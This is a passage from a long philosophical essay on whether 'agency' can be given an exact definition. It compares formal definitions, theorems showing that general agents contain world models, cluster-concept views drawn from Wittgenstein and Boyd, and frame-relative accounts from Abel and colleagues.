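Philosophers soon found awkward cases. A person who searches a drawer for matches has a purpose even if there are no matches to reach.

Research on agency could still be immature in 2026, even though the 83 years since 1943 are more than four times as long as the search from Hilbert's lecture to Turing's paper. The 1943 paper offers a classification in words, which leaves a lot to the reader's judgment, and *Agents and Devices* appeared only eight years ago. Temperature took longer to define, with about two and a half centuries between the first instruments and Thomson's definition.

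To see how much the starting date matters, suppose we begin by giving equal odds to there being a single notion of agency and to there being none. Suppose also that if there is one, researchers have a 2% chance of finding it each year. After eight years without success, the probability that it exists falls only to

0.98⁸ / (1 + 0.98⁸) ≈ 0.46.

After 83 years, it falls to about 0.16. The 2% is invented, and the true figure surely changes with how many people are working on the question and what mathematics is available to them. Elapsed time is weak evidence unless we can say when serious work began.

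### Does agency have a decision problem?

Hilbert's problem attracted talented people and also made clear which notion they needed to define. Logicians could state the problem before they had a definition of "method", but they needed one to answer it negatively.

Researchers have suggested several problems that might do this for agency. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, are interested in moral responsibility, which requires telling an act from a mere happening. They object that definitions based on the intentional stance predict behavior without explaining what starts an action. In their model, a system has a higher level with its own laws. That level sets targets, which the physical parts reach through feedback.

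Ohmura and colleagues divide agency into four levels: pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating goals, and being the source of one's own acts. They acknowledge that researchers may disagree about which level counts as agency. Discussions of responsibility usually assume the last. Responsibility therefore calls for a precise definition, but of a different notion from the one we need to predict a thermostat.

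AI safety offers a closer parallel. Some researchers want to build systems that only answer questions, to avoid the dangers of agents. Proving that such a system is not an agent would require a definition that covers every possible agent, just as proving that no method exists required one that covers every method. The need for such a proof could force researchers to agree on a definition. But people who want this guarantee are worried about particular dangers, such as a system choosing its answers to influence what happens next. They might be able to rule those out without settling borderline cases, such as whether a thermostat is an agent.

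A third problem has already led to a theorem. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so intelligent behavior doesn't need an internal one. Proving the opposite requires a claim about all capable agents, including those nobody has built.

### What capable agents must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues proved a claim of this kind in *General agents contain world models* (2025). Their agent receives a goal and the history so far, and responds with an action. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. For example, a sequence might be to reach the middle square and then land on the right-hand square at the next step. The goal's *depth* is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

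The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its probabilities never change and that every state can be reached from every other. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and acts deterministically. It doesn't assume that the agent has beliefs or a utility function. The conclusion is that we can estimate the probability P of any transition just by asking the agent what it would do for various goals, with an error of at most

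√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

On the ice, a mouse that steps right from the middle square lands on the right with probability 0.75. If δ is 0.1, the bound is about 0.20 for goals of depth 11 and 0.065 for goals of depth 101.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the mouse has to step right from the middle square ten times, walking back to the middle after each attempt. It moves left first to bet that at most r of the ten attempts will succeed, or right first to bet on more than r. The chance of more than 7 successes is 0.53 and the chance of more than 8 is 0.24, so a perfect agent switches bets when r goes from 7 to 8. It would switch there only if P were between about 0.74 and 0.84, so we can learn about the ice from its choices. More attempts would narrow the range.

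Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error was still low and shrank as the agents mastered deeper goals. However, Richens and colleagues prove that nothing definite about the probabilities can be inferred from the choices of an agent that cares only about the next step. To land on the right square as often as possible, for example, the mouse only has to know that stepping right is the better option.

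*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that the result still holds for agents that act randomly, provided δ is below 1/2. If δ is 0.1 and one bet has a success probability above 0.56, the agent has to choose that bet more than half the time, so its preference can still be inferred from its choices. Randomness makes the estimates somewhat less precise. The paper also covers environments that the agent sees only in part, and shows that the agent needs to be good at only a much smaller set of goals.

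These theorems start from one definition of a capable agent and derive a property that all such agents share, whereas Church and Kleene proved that two separate definitions define the same set of functions. Having a world model can't serve as a second definition of an agent, because a weather forecasting program has one and isn't an agent. Richens and colleagues add that although the policy encodes the model, the agent doesn't necessarily use it to plan.

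The theorems also don't apply to the systems that the four definitions classify differently. A thermostat, a clockwork mouse and AlphaGo's network each have at most one goal, so none of them is a general agent.

In 2024, Richens and Tom Everitt proved a related theorem that comes closer to the earlier definitions. It shows that an agent that can adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. *Discovering Agents* also requires adaptation, so the theorem connects that definition to knowledge of causes. But the theorem requires adaptation to many changes, while a mouse can pass the test in *Discovering Agents* by responding to a few.

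The term "world model" has no settled meaning either. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) reports that researchers use the term for predictive models, video generators and learned simulators, and that some would say an action policy implicitly contains one.

### From coherent choices to utilities

An older family of results looks more like the convergence of the 1930s. In the 1940s von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern considered preferences between lotteries, which give various outcomes with known probabilities. They required four things:

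- Any two lotteries can be compared.
- The preferences never run in a circle.
- If A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, never changes which is preferred.

Preferences meet these conditions if and only if some utility function always gives the preferred lottery the higher expected utility. This function can assign 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. If a mouse is indifferent between a crumb for certain and a 0.3 chance of a whole piece of cheese and otherwise nothing, the crumb has a utility of 0.3. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the idea to cases without known probabilities and derived the chooser's beliefs as well.

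The two definitions are equivalent, even though one is a list of rules for choosing and the other is a formula. But both apply to a complete set of preferences, and the four definitions of agency disagree about which systems have preferences. Richens and colleagues point out that Savage's theorem requires a ranking of all possible actions, whereas a policy reveals only the top-ranked one. We can also fit beliefs and utilities to a purely random policy.

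The good regulator theorem of 1970 is sometimes cited as another link, because Roger Conant and Ross Ashby concluded from it that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem actually shows that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible has a deterministic policy. A policy of doing the same thing in every situation is deterministic, so something that never responds to its environment could qualify as a model.

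### Failure without a refutation

Much of the recent work belongs to *agent foundations*, the search for a mathematical theory of agents, largely for the sake of AI safety. The forum post *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* argues that nothing achieved in the field makes this goal feel any closer. It adds that people fail and give up, but nobody has a principled argument that the goal is impossible. Its author has marked the post as incoherent and under major revision, so it is best read as a suggestion.

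The suggested argument copies the structure of one by Immanuel Kant, who held that there were only three concepts of God and that none had enough content to support a proof of God's existence. A critic of agent foundations would list every level of abstraction at which someone could define agency, then show that no definition at any level could support the theorems researchers in the field want to prove.

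Von Neumann remarked in 1927 that he had no idea how to prove the decision problem unsolvable, and nine years later Church and Turing had both done it. It would therefore be a mistake to read too much into the lack of a refutation of agent foundations. But Church and Turing knew exactly what they were refuting. According to the post, nobody seems to know what agent foundations should be doing, which makes it hard to prove that it can't be done.

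Machines might speed up this research. In 1921, Behmann imagined that a machine might one day do the calculating that settles mathematical questions. Given two exact definitions of agency and a way of translating between them, a theorem prover could look for a proof that they agree or for a system on which they differ.

Choosing a definition is a separate task from proving theorems about it. A machine could prove that the primitive recursive functions leave out Ackermann's function, but this is a flaw in them as a definition of computability only if we want to include everything a clerk can calculate. *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy and Wisdom* describes philosophy as the work of turning confusing subjects into formal fields, gives agent foundations as an example, and argues that human-level AI could do this work too. If so, machines could also help to choose definitions. People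 would still have to recognize that a proposed definition captures what they mean, as Gödel did with Turing's.

### What would count for and against immaturity

If the first reading is right, new definitions should increasingly turn out to be equivalent to old ones, perhaps after small repairs. Changing an arbitrary part of a definition, such as the list of possible goals, should make less and less difference. Researchers should also drop some definitions for reasons their supporters accept. And a definition designed for one problem should prove useful for others, as the 1930s definitions of computability did in 1970, when the Russian mathematician Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that the process Hilbert had asked for in 1900 doesn't exist.

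The record so far is mixed. Cifuentes extended a theorem about agents by weakening its assumptions, which is how a young field ought to progress. But Ohmura and colleagues added a definition meant to capture something different, and nobody has yet shown that any two of the four earlier definitions agree.

A few more years of disagreement would be only weak evidence against the first reading. The evidence would be stronger if each definition of agency gained equivalent formulations and useful theorems but remained provably different from the others, as happened with definitions of random sequences, because the research would then be mature and there would still be several notions of agency.

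An impossibility theorem would be even worse for this reading. Arrow proved that no voting procedure can meet all of his conditions, which ended the search for one. Someone might likewise prove that no definition of agency can meet a short list of conditions that nearly everyone accepts. The "no-go theorem" of McGregor and colleagues is a step toward such a proof, but it applies only to definitions that are based on behavior alone and allow any goals and beliefs.

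## Second reading: agency is a cluster concept

Research on agency could mature without producing a single definition, because the word may not refer to a single kind of thing. A slime mold, which has no brain or nerves, can find the shortest route through a maze to food. If someone cuts that route, it soon finds the next best one. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, describes how different scientists would probably see the slime mold. A control theorist would see a minimal agent made of feedback loops, and a developmental biologist would see clear goal-directed behavior. A cognitive scientist would probably deny that it is an agent, because it has no memory system and doesn't represent its goal. A computer scientist would see optimization without "true" agency. All four could agree about everything the slime mold does and still disagree about whether it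 is an agent.

### Games, species and banks

People who call agency a cluster concept may mean any of three things, and each leads us to expect different results from attempts to formalize agency.

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that no single feature is common to all games. Chess has a winner and a loser, but a child's game of throwing a ball against a wall has neither, and solitaire has no opponent. He concluded that games are connected by overlapping similarities, like those between members of a family, and called this *family resemblance*. If agency works this way, any definition that requires a particular feature will exclude some systems that people call agents.

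A family resemblance concept can still have an exact definition. We could define an agent as a system with at least three features from a list of five. No single feature would be required, and 16 of the 32 possible combinations would qualify. With a list of six, two agents might have no features in common. Such a rule is precise if each feature is, but someone else could choose a different list or require four features, and ordinary usage wouldn't show who was right. We should therefore expect people to propose many exact definitions without agreeing on one.

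The philosopher Richard Boyd described a more tightly connected kind of cluster, the *homeostatic property cluster*, with biological species as his main example. Tigers usually have stripes, have four legs and eat meat, though a tiger that loses a leg is still a tiger. These features occur together because tigers share ancestors, breed with one another and develop in similar ways. If agency is such a cluster, definitions that use different features should agree about most natural systems and disagree mainly about unusual or artificial ones. Researchers might also converge on a definition of the mechanism that holds the features together.

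Or the word might simply be ambiguous, like "bank". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) point out in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that an agent in law is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal. That is almost the opposite of pursuing one's own goals. Other senses of "agent" may be close enough that people don't notice when they switch between them. If ambiguity is the explanation, each sense could have its own exact definition, and independent definitions of the same sense should converge, as they did for Martin-Löf randomness and, separately, for Schnorr randomness.

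### How different fields use the word

In biology, the John Templeton Foundation (2023) describes agency as the capacity to make goal-directed changes to oneself and one's environment. Its example is a film that the biologist David Rogers made in the late 1950s, in which a white blood cell chases a zigzagging bacterium and eats it. The foundation adds that biologists have no widely accepted theory of agency, although they have theories of replication and metabolism.

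Philosophers have usually based their accounts of agency on people. The standard view explains actions by mental states. For example, a person reaches for a cup because they want coffee and believe the cup contains some. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* adds that some beings seem to have genuine agency without being capable of intentional action. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, argues that starting from intentional action makes these simpler forms of agency hard to explain.

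Computer scientists have used much broader definitions. A leading textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig (1995) defines an agent as anything we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat. But some recent definitions are narrow. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) notes that the AI company Anthropic describes agents as systems in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools, a definition that excludes mice.

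Hallgren also lists which features six fields need in their models. Cognitive scientists need memory and an ability to represent other people's thoughts, while control engineers need very little memory and no such ability. Yet all six fields need goal-directedness, which counts against the idea that agents have nothing in common. The list is only weak evidence, because Hallgren calls it illustrative and did not survey how researchers use the word. "Goal" may also be ambiguous. In evolutionary models the goal is fitness, whereas for a control engineer it might be a temperature of 20 degrees.

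### Individuality, asymmetry and norms

Many definitions of agency rely on words such as "action" and "goal" without explaining them. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) tries to avoid this by starting from three conditions.

The first is *individuality*. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, without needing an observer to draw the boundary. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them, but a cell builds and repairs its own membrane.

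An agent must also be the source of its activity, which Barandiaran and colleagues call *interactional asymmetry*. They considered requiring it to supply the energy, but a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind. Measuring statistical influence doesn't work well either, because a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off follow nearly the same path. Their solution is that an agent changes the conditions of the interaction:

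dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q.

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The first two equations treat agent and environment alike, since changes in each depend on both. The third equation is asymmetric, because the agent's own state changes one of the conditions, p, during some period T. The diver's leg muscles end the contact with solid ground, and gravity then pulls the diver down.

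The remaining condition is *normativity*. The interaction must be able to succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself. For a cell, that standard is whether the interaction helps it to keep going. Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individual | Source of the interaction | Meets its own norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
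| Cell whose sugar level balances by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming toward food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the bacterium is an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues claim that the three conditions are each necessary and jointly sufficient, so they don't regard agency as a loose cluster. But their explanation of why the conditions belong together is very close to Boyd's idea. They describe a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other, supports at least one other and would run down on its own. The processes' dependence on each other makes the network an individual, and its need to keep going gives it norms. Because it needs energy and materials from outside, it has to regulate its exchanges with the environment. An agent is a network of this kind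 that adjusts those exchanges in ways that help maintain it.

The processes can be chemical, but they can also be patterns of brain activity or social habits, so the definition could apply to systems that aren't alive.

### Bacteria, thermostats, companies and language models

Other researchers would add different features. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) requires an agent to model the world, use the model to compare possible actions, and reliably choose the best. Someone deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus does this by weighing the exercise against the chance of getting wet.

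*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) divides systems into those that simply react, those that have memory but follow fixed rules, and those whose rules change as a result of their own activity. Only systems in the third group can be agents, but not all of them are, so the hierarchy isn't a full definition of agency.

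Here is a rough assessment of four systems against these features:

| Feature | Bacterium | Thermostat | Company | Language model with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintains itself | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Changes how it interacts with its surroundings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has norms of its own | Yes | No | Arguably | Doubtful |
| Compares actions using a model | No | No | Yes | Often |
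| Changes its own rules | To some extent | No | Yes | To some extent |

A company replaces its staff and equipment and goes bankrupt if it keeps losing money, so survival gives it something like a norm. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live*, argues that an approach like Barandiaran and colleagues' can establish the agency of groups and human-machine systems, while the philosophical approach based on intentions can't. But a company's identity depends partly on courts and registrars.

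A language-model system relies on engineers to keep its servers running, and its goals come largely from its training and its users' requests. During a task, it can plan, keep notes and change its approach, but its weights usually stay fixed.

The distinction in the last row of the table is not clear-cut. Kagan and colleagues class an ordinary on/off thermostat as a system that simply reacts, but class a "bang bang" thermostat, which also switches between on and off, as one with memory. A changing rule can also be redescribed as a fixed one. If a thermostat reverses its behavior after detecting that its heater is wired backwards, we can say either that its rule has changed or that it always follows the same rule and has stored one bit of information about the wiring.

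Bent proposes that an AI agent must, at minimum, make lasting changes to its environment, pursue goals through plans with several steps, and remember the state of the environment between interactions. A bacterium doesn't plan, so these requirements would exclude it, although Barandiaran and colleagues treat it as a model agent. Their definition would exclude a language-model system that meets all of Bent's requirements but does nothing to maintain itself.

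This is good evidence that "agency" is ambiguous, because each side's clearest example fails the other's test and no further facts about bacteria or language models would resolve the disagreement. Bent is concerned only with AI, and uses "agenticness" to avoid redefining agency in the philosophical sense. Adlam and colleagues also accept that different fields may need different concepts.

However, ambiguity between fields can't explain why the four formal definitions compared earlier classify thermostats differently, because most of them come from AI research and all draw on Dennett's intentional stance.

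### Profiles instead of verdicts

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose describing each AI system by a profile. They compare seven definitions from computer science and arrive at four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5. *Autonomy* is how much the system can do without outside direction. *Efficacy* combines how much it can change its environment with how much that environment matters to people. *Goal complexity* measures how difficult its goals are to plan for and balance, and *generality* measures how many kinds of task it can do. They give profiles for four systems, the newest of which dates from 2024:

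| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Claude scores at least as high as ChatGPT on every dimension, so we can rank those two. The car scores higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality, so we can't rank them without deciding how much each dimension matters. The car leads by 14 to 13 if we add the levels, but Claude leads by 19 to 18 if we count generality three times. Adding levels is itself questionable, because the step from level 1 to level 2 may not be as large as the step from 3 to 4.

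Systems with limited powers get level 3 for efficacy if they act directly on the physical world but only level 2 if they act through people, so a thermostat would score higher than ChatGPT-3.5. That makes some sense for regulation, which is what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have in mind, since a faulty heater can hurt someone directly, but it makes less sense as a measure of agency. They describe the levels as initial guidance that needs refinement.

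Profiles also don't remove the need for definitions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel still hold that something with no goal, or no way to affect its environment, isn't an agent. For goal complexity, they suggest several measures, including description length and the computing resources needed to achieve the goal. These can rank the same goals differently. The rules of Go are short, but playing it well takes a great deal of computing. Typing out a particular list of a million random digits takes almost no computing, but the goal has a very long description. Profiles therefore replace one disagreement about agency with several smaller ones about its dimensions, some of which may be easier to settle.

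### Loose concepts and exact successors

People also used the word "calculable" loosely before the 1930s. The philosopher Stewart Shapiro has argued that the word had what Friedrich Waismann called *open texture*, meaning that existing usage didn't settle every case that might arise. One of Waismann's examples was a creature that seemed to be an ordinary cat but then grew to a gigantic size. We have no rule for whether to call it a cat, because we have never needed one.

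In 1900, a mathematician could reasonably have either accepted or denied that the following two functions are calculable. The first gives 1 for every input if some unproved conjecture is true, and 0 for every input if it is false. One of two very simple routines computes it, but nobody knows which. The second has values that would take longer than the age of the universe to work out. Modern computability theory counts both functions as computable. On Shapiro's view, the work of the 1930s helped to sharpen the concept of computability as well as describe it.

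People use "agent" loosely, but the word could still have an exact definition, and it may have more than one. For example, if we define "calculable" more narrowly as calculable in a reasonable amount of time, we get a different class of functions, which computer scientists study separately.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the replacement of a loose concept with an exact one *explication*. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he gave four criteria for the new concept: it should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most cases, exact, fruitful (useful for stating many general laws or theorems), and as simple as the other three criteria allow. One of his examples was "fish", which in everyday language used to include whales. Zoologists excluded whales because the remaining animals had much more in common, which made the concept more fruitful though less similar to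 the old one.

We can apply these criteria to the definition in *Discovering Agents*, which counts a system as an agent if it would adapt its policy when its actions had different effects.

On similarity, the definition gives the expected answers for a mouse and a rock. It does less well with a bacterium, which would presumably keep the same swimming rule if someone reversed the effect of its movements, though natural selection might eventually change the rule in its descendants. The definition therefore seems to treat the bacterium much like a thermostat, which is an agent only together with the process that designed it, and many biologists would find that odd.

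The definition is exact once someone has drawn a causal model, but it doesn't specify which variables are mechanisms. It is fairly fruitful, because Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions under certain assumptions, and a related theorem connects adaptation to causal knowledge. The basic idea is also simple. The definition is therefore a promising explication for predicting how an AI system would behave in new conditions, but a poor one for studying bacteria.

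Carnap held that explications are more or less satisfactory rather than true or false, so both groups could be right to choose differently. The deliberative concept that Adlam and colleagues use has also been fruitful. They show that a purely quantum system can't be an agent in their sense, because an agent has to copy its model of the world to compare several actions, and quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state. This argument wouldn't apply to a broader concept that included thermostats, because thermostats don't compare actions.

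### Definitions of life

Biologists have a similar problem defining life. *On the Liveliness of Artificial Life* (2023) collects 135 definitions, the oldest from 1855. Here too, something can have some of the features without the others. The philosopher Carol Cleland told OpenMind that viruses are alive if Darwinian evolution defines life, but not if metabolism does. A mule has a metabolism but usually can't reproduce. Fire is hard to exclude under some definitions based on metabolism.

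Machery, in *Why I Stopped Worrying About the Definition of Life*, argues that defining life is either impossible or pointless. It is impossible if we mean the everyday concept, because psychologists have found that people hardly ever use definitions to classify things. People recognize typical members of a category faster and more reliably than unusual ones, which is hard to explain if they are checking a definition. Experiments also found no difference in how long people take to process "murder" and "kill", although we might expect "murder" to take longer if its definition included killing.

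If we mean a scientific concept of life instead, each field will want its own. People who study the origin of life need a definition broad enough to include the simplest organisms. People who try to create life in computers need a strict one, since otherwise critics will say that their programs have passed an easy test. Machery concludes that we would end up with many definitions, and that choosing one would be pointless. He also says that a definition doesn't necessarily remove vagueness. If a "flog" is anything blue and square, a greenish-blue square is still a borderline case.

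The evidence about everyday concepts is weaker than it seems, because a concept can have typical and less typical examples and still be definable. In 1983, the psychologists Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, although "odd number" has an exact definition that most people know.

Machery's point about scientific concepts applies more directly to agency, where different fields clearly have different purposes. Bich and Green (2016), in *Is defining life pointless*, argue that definitions of life can be useful in research even without consensus. As Quanta Magazine explains, NASA can use whichever definition helps it build a machine to look for life on other planets, while physicians use another to decide when a patient has died. Other philosophers consider this a cop-out. In line with the immaturity reading,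 Cleland and the astrobiologist Christopher Chyba hope that scientists will discover what all living things have in common, as chemists discovered that water is H₂O.

Bent notes that different benchmarks for AI "agents" test different abilities, so their results are hard to compare. A shared definition would help with this practical problem even if we learned nothing from it about what agency really is.

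### Whether the features occur together

In living things, many of the proposed features occur together. A bacterium's membrane, metabolism and movement depend on one another, as Boyd's account would lead us to expect. If its metabolism stops, it soon stops swimming and its membrane eventually breaks down. The connection is imperfect even in bacteria, though. The biologist Julius Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* swims toward some chemicals it can't metabolize. In those cases it regulates its movement in a way that does nothing to keep it alive.

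Engineers can add and remove features of a machine separately. Giving a language model access to a computer lets it affect much more of the world, but doesn't make it maintain itself. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four profiles, efficacy and goal complexity have a correlation of 0.94, while autonomy and generality have a correlation of −0.43. Four hand-picked systems provide almost no evidence, but the same calculation would be informative for several hundred organisms, machines and organizations, if researchers chose them without considering whether they seemed like agents.

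If agency is a cluster of the kind Boyd described, most of these systems should have either nearly all the features or very few, and removing one feature should usually weaken the others. If the word is ambiguous, we should find separate groups, such as systems that maintain themselves and systems that plan. If only family resemblance connects agents, the systems should be spread across many combinations of features with no clear gaps.

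Some features may also be linked mathematically. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that succeeds at a wide enough range of goals that take many steps must contain a model of its environment. If researchers proved enough theorems like this, definitions that started from different features could pick out the same systems.

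## Third reading: agency depends on the observer

Researchers could agree on a list of features that make something an agent and still disagree about which systems have them. Abel and colleagues argue that such disagreement is unavoidable. They start from four conditions, adapted from those of Barandiaran and colleagues: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to pursue that goal. To judge whether a system meets any of these conditions, they argue, we must make a choice that the system itself doesn't determine. Together, the four choices make up a frame.

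### Four choices

To say what an agent does, we have to decide where it ends and its surroundings begin. Abel and colleagues use the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. If the person is feeling their way across a dark room, we might treat the stick as part of them, since they use it much like a hand. If they are examining the stick, it belongs to their surroundings.

The source of an action can be just as unclear. A wall hit by a wrecking ball moves because of the ball and its operator, whereas a bird that flaps its wings moves itself. The method in *Discovering Agents* needs a causal model to draw this distinction, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables the model includes.

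It is too easy to attribute goals to a system. A broken thermostat that sets every room to 20 degrees behaves as if it wanted 20 degrees, and a rock behaves as if it wanted to convince everyone that it was a rock. To dismiss such goals as meaningless, we need a further principle, such as Dennett's test of whether the goal helps us understand the system.

Adaptation depends on what counts as a change. A thermostat changes its output when the room cools, so it adapts. But it follows the same rule every day, so we could equally say that it never adapts. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something.

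Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They leave an exact definition of a frame, and a formal proof that agency depends on one, to future work.

The boundary is the weakest of the four cases, because moving it changes which object we are asking about. A person might weigh 70 kilograms without the stick and 71 with it, but this doesn't show that weight depends on the observer. Abel and colleagues anticipate the objection and reply that their argument doesn't rest on boundaries alone.

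Even if the conditions depend on the frame, agency may depend on it only for some systems, such as the thermostat. An agent has to meet all four conditions, so a system that fails one of them in every frame is not an agent in any frame. The rock in the pipe, for example, has only one output, so it doesn't adapt even if we count any change of output as adaptation.

### Definitions with the choices written in

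Several later papers make choices like these explicit. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) requires, among other things, that the available state of a system and its surroundings not fully determine its actions. The paper writes this as H(A | S) > 0, where H measures in bits how uncertain the action A is once we know the state S. Whether a system meets this condition can depend on which variables we include in S. For the thermostat that switches on at 19 degrees and off at 21, H is above 0 if S is the temperature alone, but 0 if S also includes which threshold the room crossed last.

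*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines an agent relative to a way of observing outputs, a way of grouping detailed states into coarser ones, two time horizons and a policy for keeping the system in order. Comparisons between systems are valid only if these choices match. The paper nevertheless denies that this dependence is "an arbitrary observer effect", because the choices specify which level of description a claim is about. In quantum theory, *Causality from the spectrum* (2026) takes the dependence about as far as possible by defining an agent as only a grouping of an input and an output, so dividing the same quantum system differently gives different agents.

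Ohmura and colleagues criticize the intentional stance because, under it, whether a system counts as an agent can vary with what the observer takes agency to be. They look for agency in the system's internal organization instead.

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, take the opposite view. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to one another rather than a property of an individual, and that researchers should study when people make these attributions. They cite a study in which some people described a chatbot as an agent after talking to it and others didn't. They also warn that companies may benefit from calling their products agents, because the label can shift blame away from the developers. Their question is worth studying, but some attributions could still be mistaken even though people disagree about them,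 just as some people are wrong about whether 91 is prime.

### Relative and arbitrary

Velocity is the standard example of something that is relative without being arbitrary. If a passenger walks forward at 1 meter per second on a train moving at 30, their speed is 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the platform. At very high speeds simple addition fails, but Einstein's rule still gives an exact answer:

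w = (u + v) / (1 + uv/c²),

where u is the train's speed, v is the passenger's speed relative to the train and c is the speed of light. Someone on the platform who knows u and v can work out w without looking at the passenger. And if the passenger bumps into someone, the collision happens in every frame.

*How Do Causes Depend on Us* distinguishes some ways a truth can depend on people. One is through a hidden parameter, as when "it is three o'clock" leaves out the time zone. Another is purely practical. "Visible light" means light within a certain range of wavelengths, which we can state without mentioning anyone. Human eyes only explain why we have a word for that range. If agency depends on us only in this way, then "this is an agent" can be true or false without reference to an observer. Abel and colleagues need the stronger claim that "this is an agent" has a hidden parameter.

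If it does, we can ask whether laws like Einstein's connect the frames. The answer is different for each part of a frame.

### Moving the boundary

Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, discusses a game-playing program that shrinks each screen image before processing it. We can treat the shrinking as part of the program or as part of the game, and the program plays the same way either way. Jiang points out that the expected return of a fixed policy (the average reward it collects) doesn't depend on the boundary either, although the best possible policy does.

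Whether a mouse acts optimally can depend on where an observer draws the boundary between the mouse and its environment. Suppose a mouse can't tell red from green, and the cheese is on the left when a lamp is red and on the right when it is green, each half the time. The mouse always goes left and finds the cheese with probability 0.5. If its eyes count as part of the mouse, it receives light of two colors, and a better policy would find the cheese every time. If its eyes count as part of the environment, it receives the same gray signal on every trial, and no policy can do better than 0.5, so always going left is optimal.

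Moving the boundary outward never lowers the best possible result, because the mouse can ignore the color of the light and do anything it could do with the gray signal. But we can't work out how much the result rises without knowing what information the eyes discard.

### Swapping the agent and the environment

In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) consider a different change of viewpoint, from the agent to its environment. A system's *empowerment* is how much its actions influence what it later observes, and its *plasticity* is how much its observations influence what it later does. The environment also receives and sends signals, so we can calculate both quantities for it. Abel and colleagues prove that the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and that the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity.

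For example, suppose a room is cold or warm with equal probability. The thermostat responds correctly to the temperature with probability 0.9, and the next reading is warm if and only if the heater was on. The thermostat's plasticity is then 0.53 bits and its empowerment is 0.47 bits, and the two values are swapped for the room.

Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if both quantities are above zero. By their theorem, the room would then be an agent whenever the thermostat is. A perfectly reliable thermostat would not be an agent, because its plasticity is 1 bit but its empowerment is 0. Anyone who knows the first reading can predict the switch, so the switch adds no information about the second reading. We can avoid this result by measuring the highest empowerment in a set of possible thermostats, as the definition allows, but then we have to choose the set.

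The theorem also assumes a fixed interface, the signals that pass between the two sides. It doesn't cover what happens to either quantity if the interface moves.

### Describing a system more coarsely

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) connects detailed descriptions with coarser ones. One example is an actor-critic system, a reinforcement learner with two parts. The critic tries to predict how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses actions that the critic rates highly. Neither part aims at the reward. But Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a coarser model with a single reward-maximizing agent gives the right predictions, even after the interventions that the coarser model covers.

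They also prove a result in the other direction. If none of the parts would change its rule of behavior when its circumstances changed, no coarser description can turn them into an agent that adapts. This holds when the description preserves every distinction among the inputs and includes only interventions that correspond to interventions on the parts.

The proviso about inputs is important because describing inputs too coarsely can make a fixed rule seem to change. Suppose a thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold but not when it is cool, and we describe both as "below 20". If a room below 20 is usually cold in winter and cool in spring, the thermostat will seem to change its policy with the seasons.

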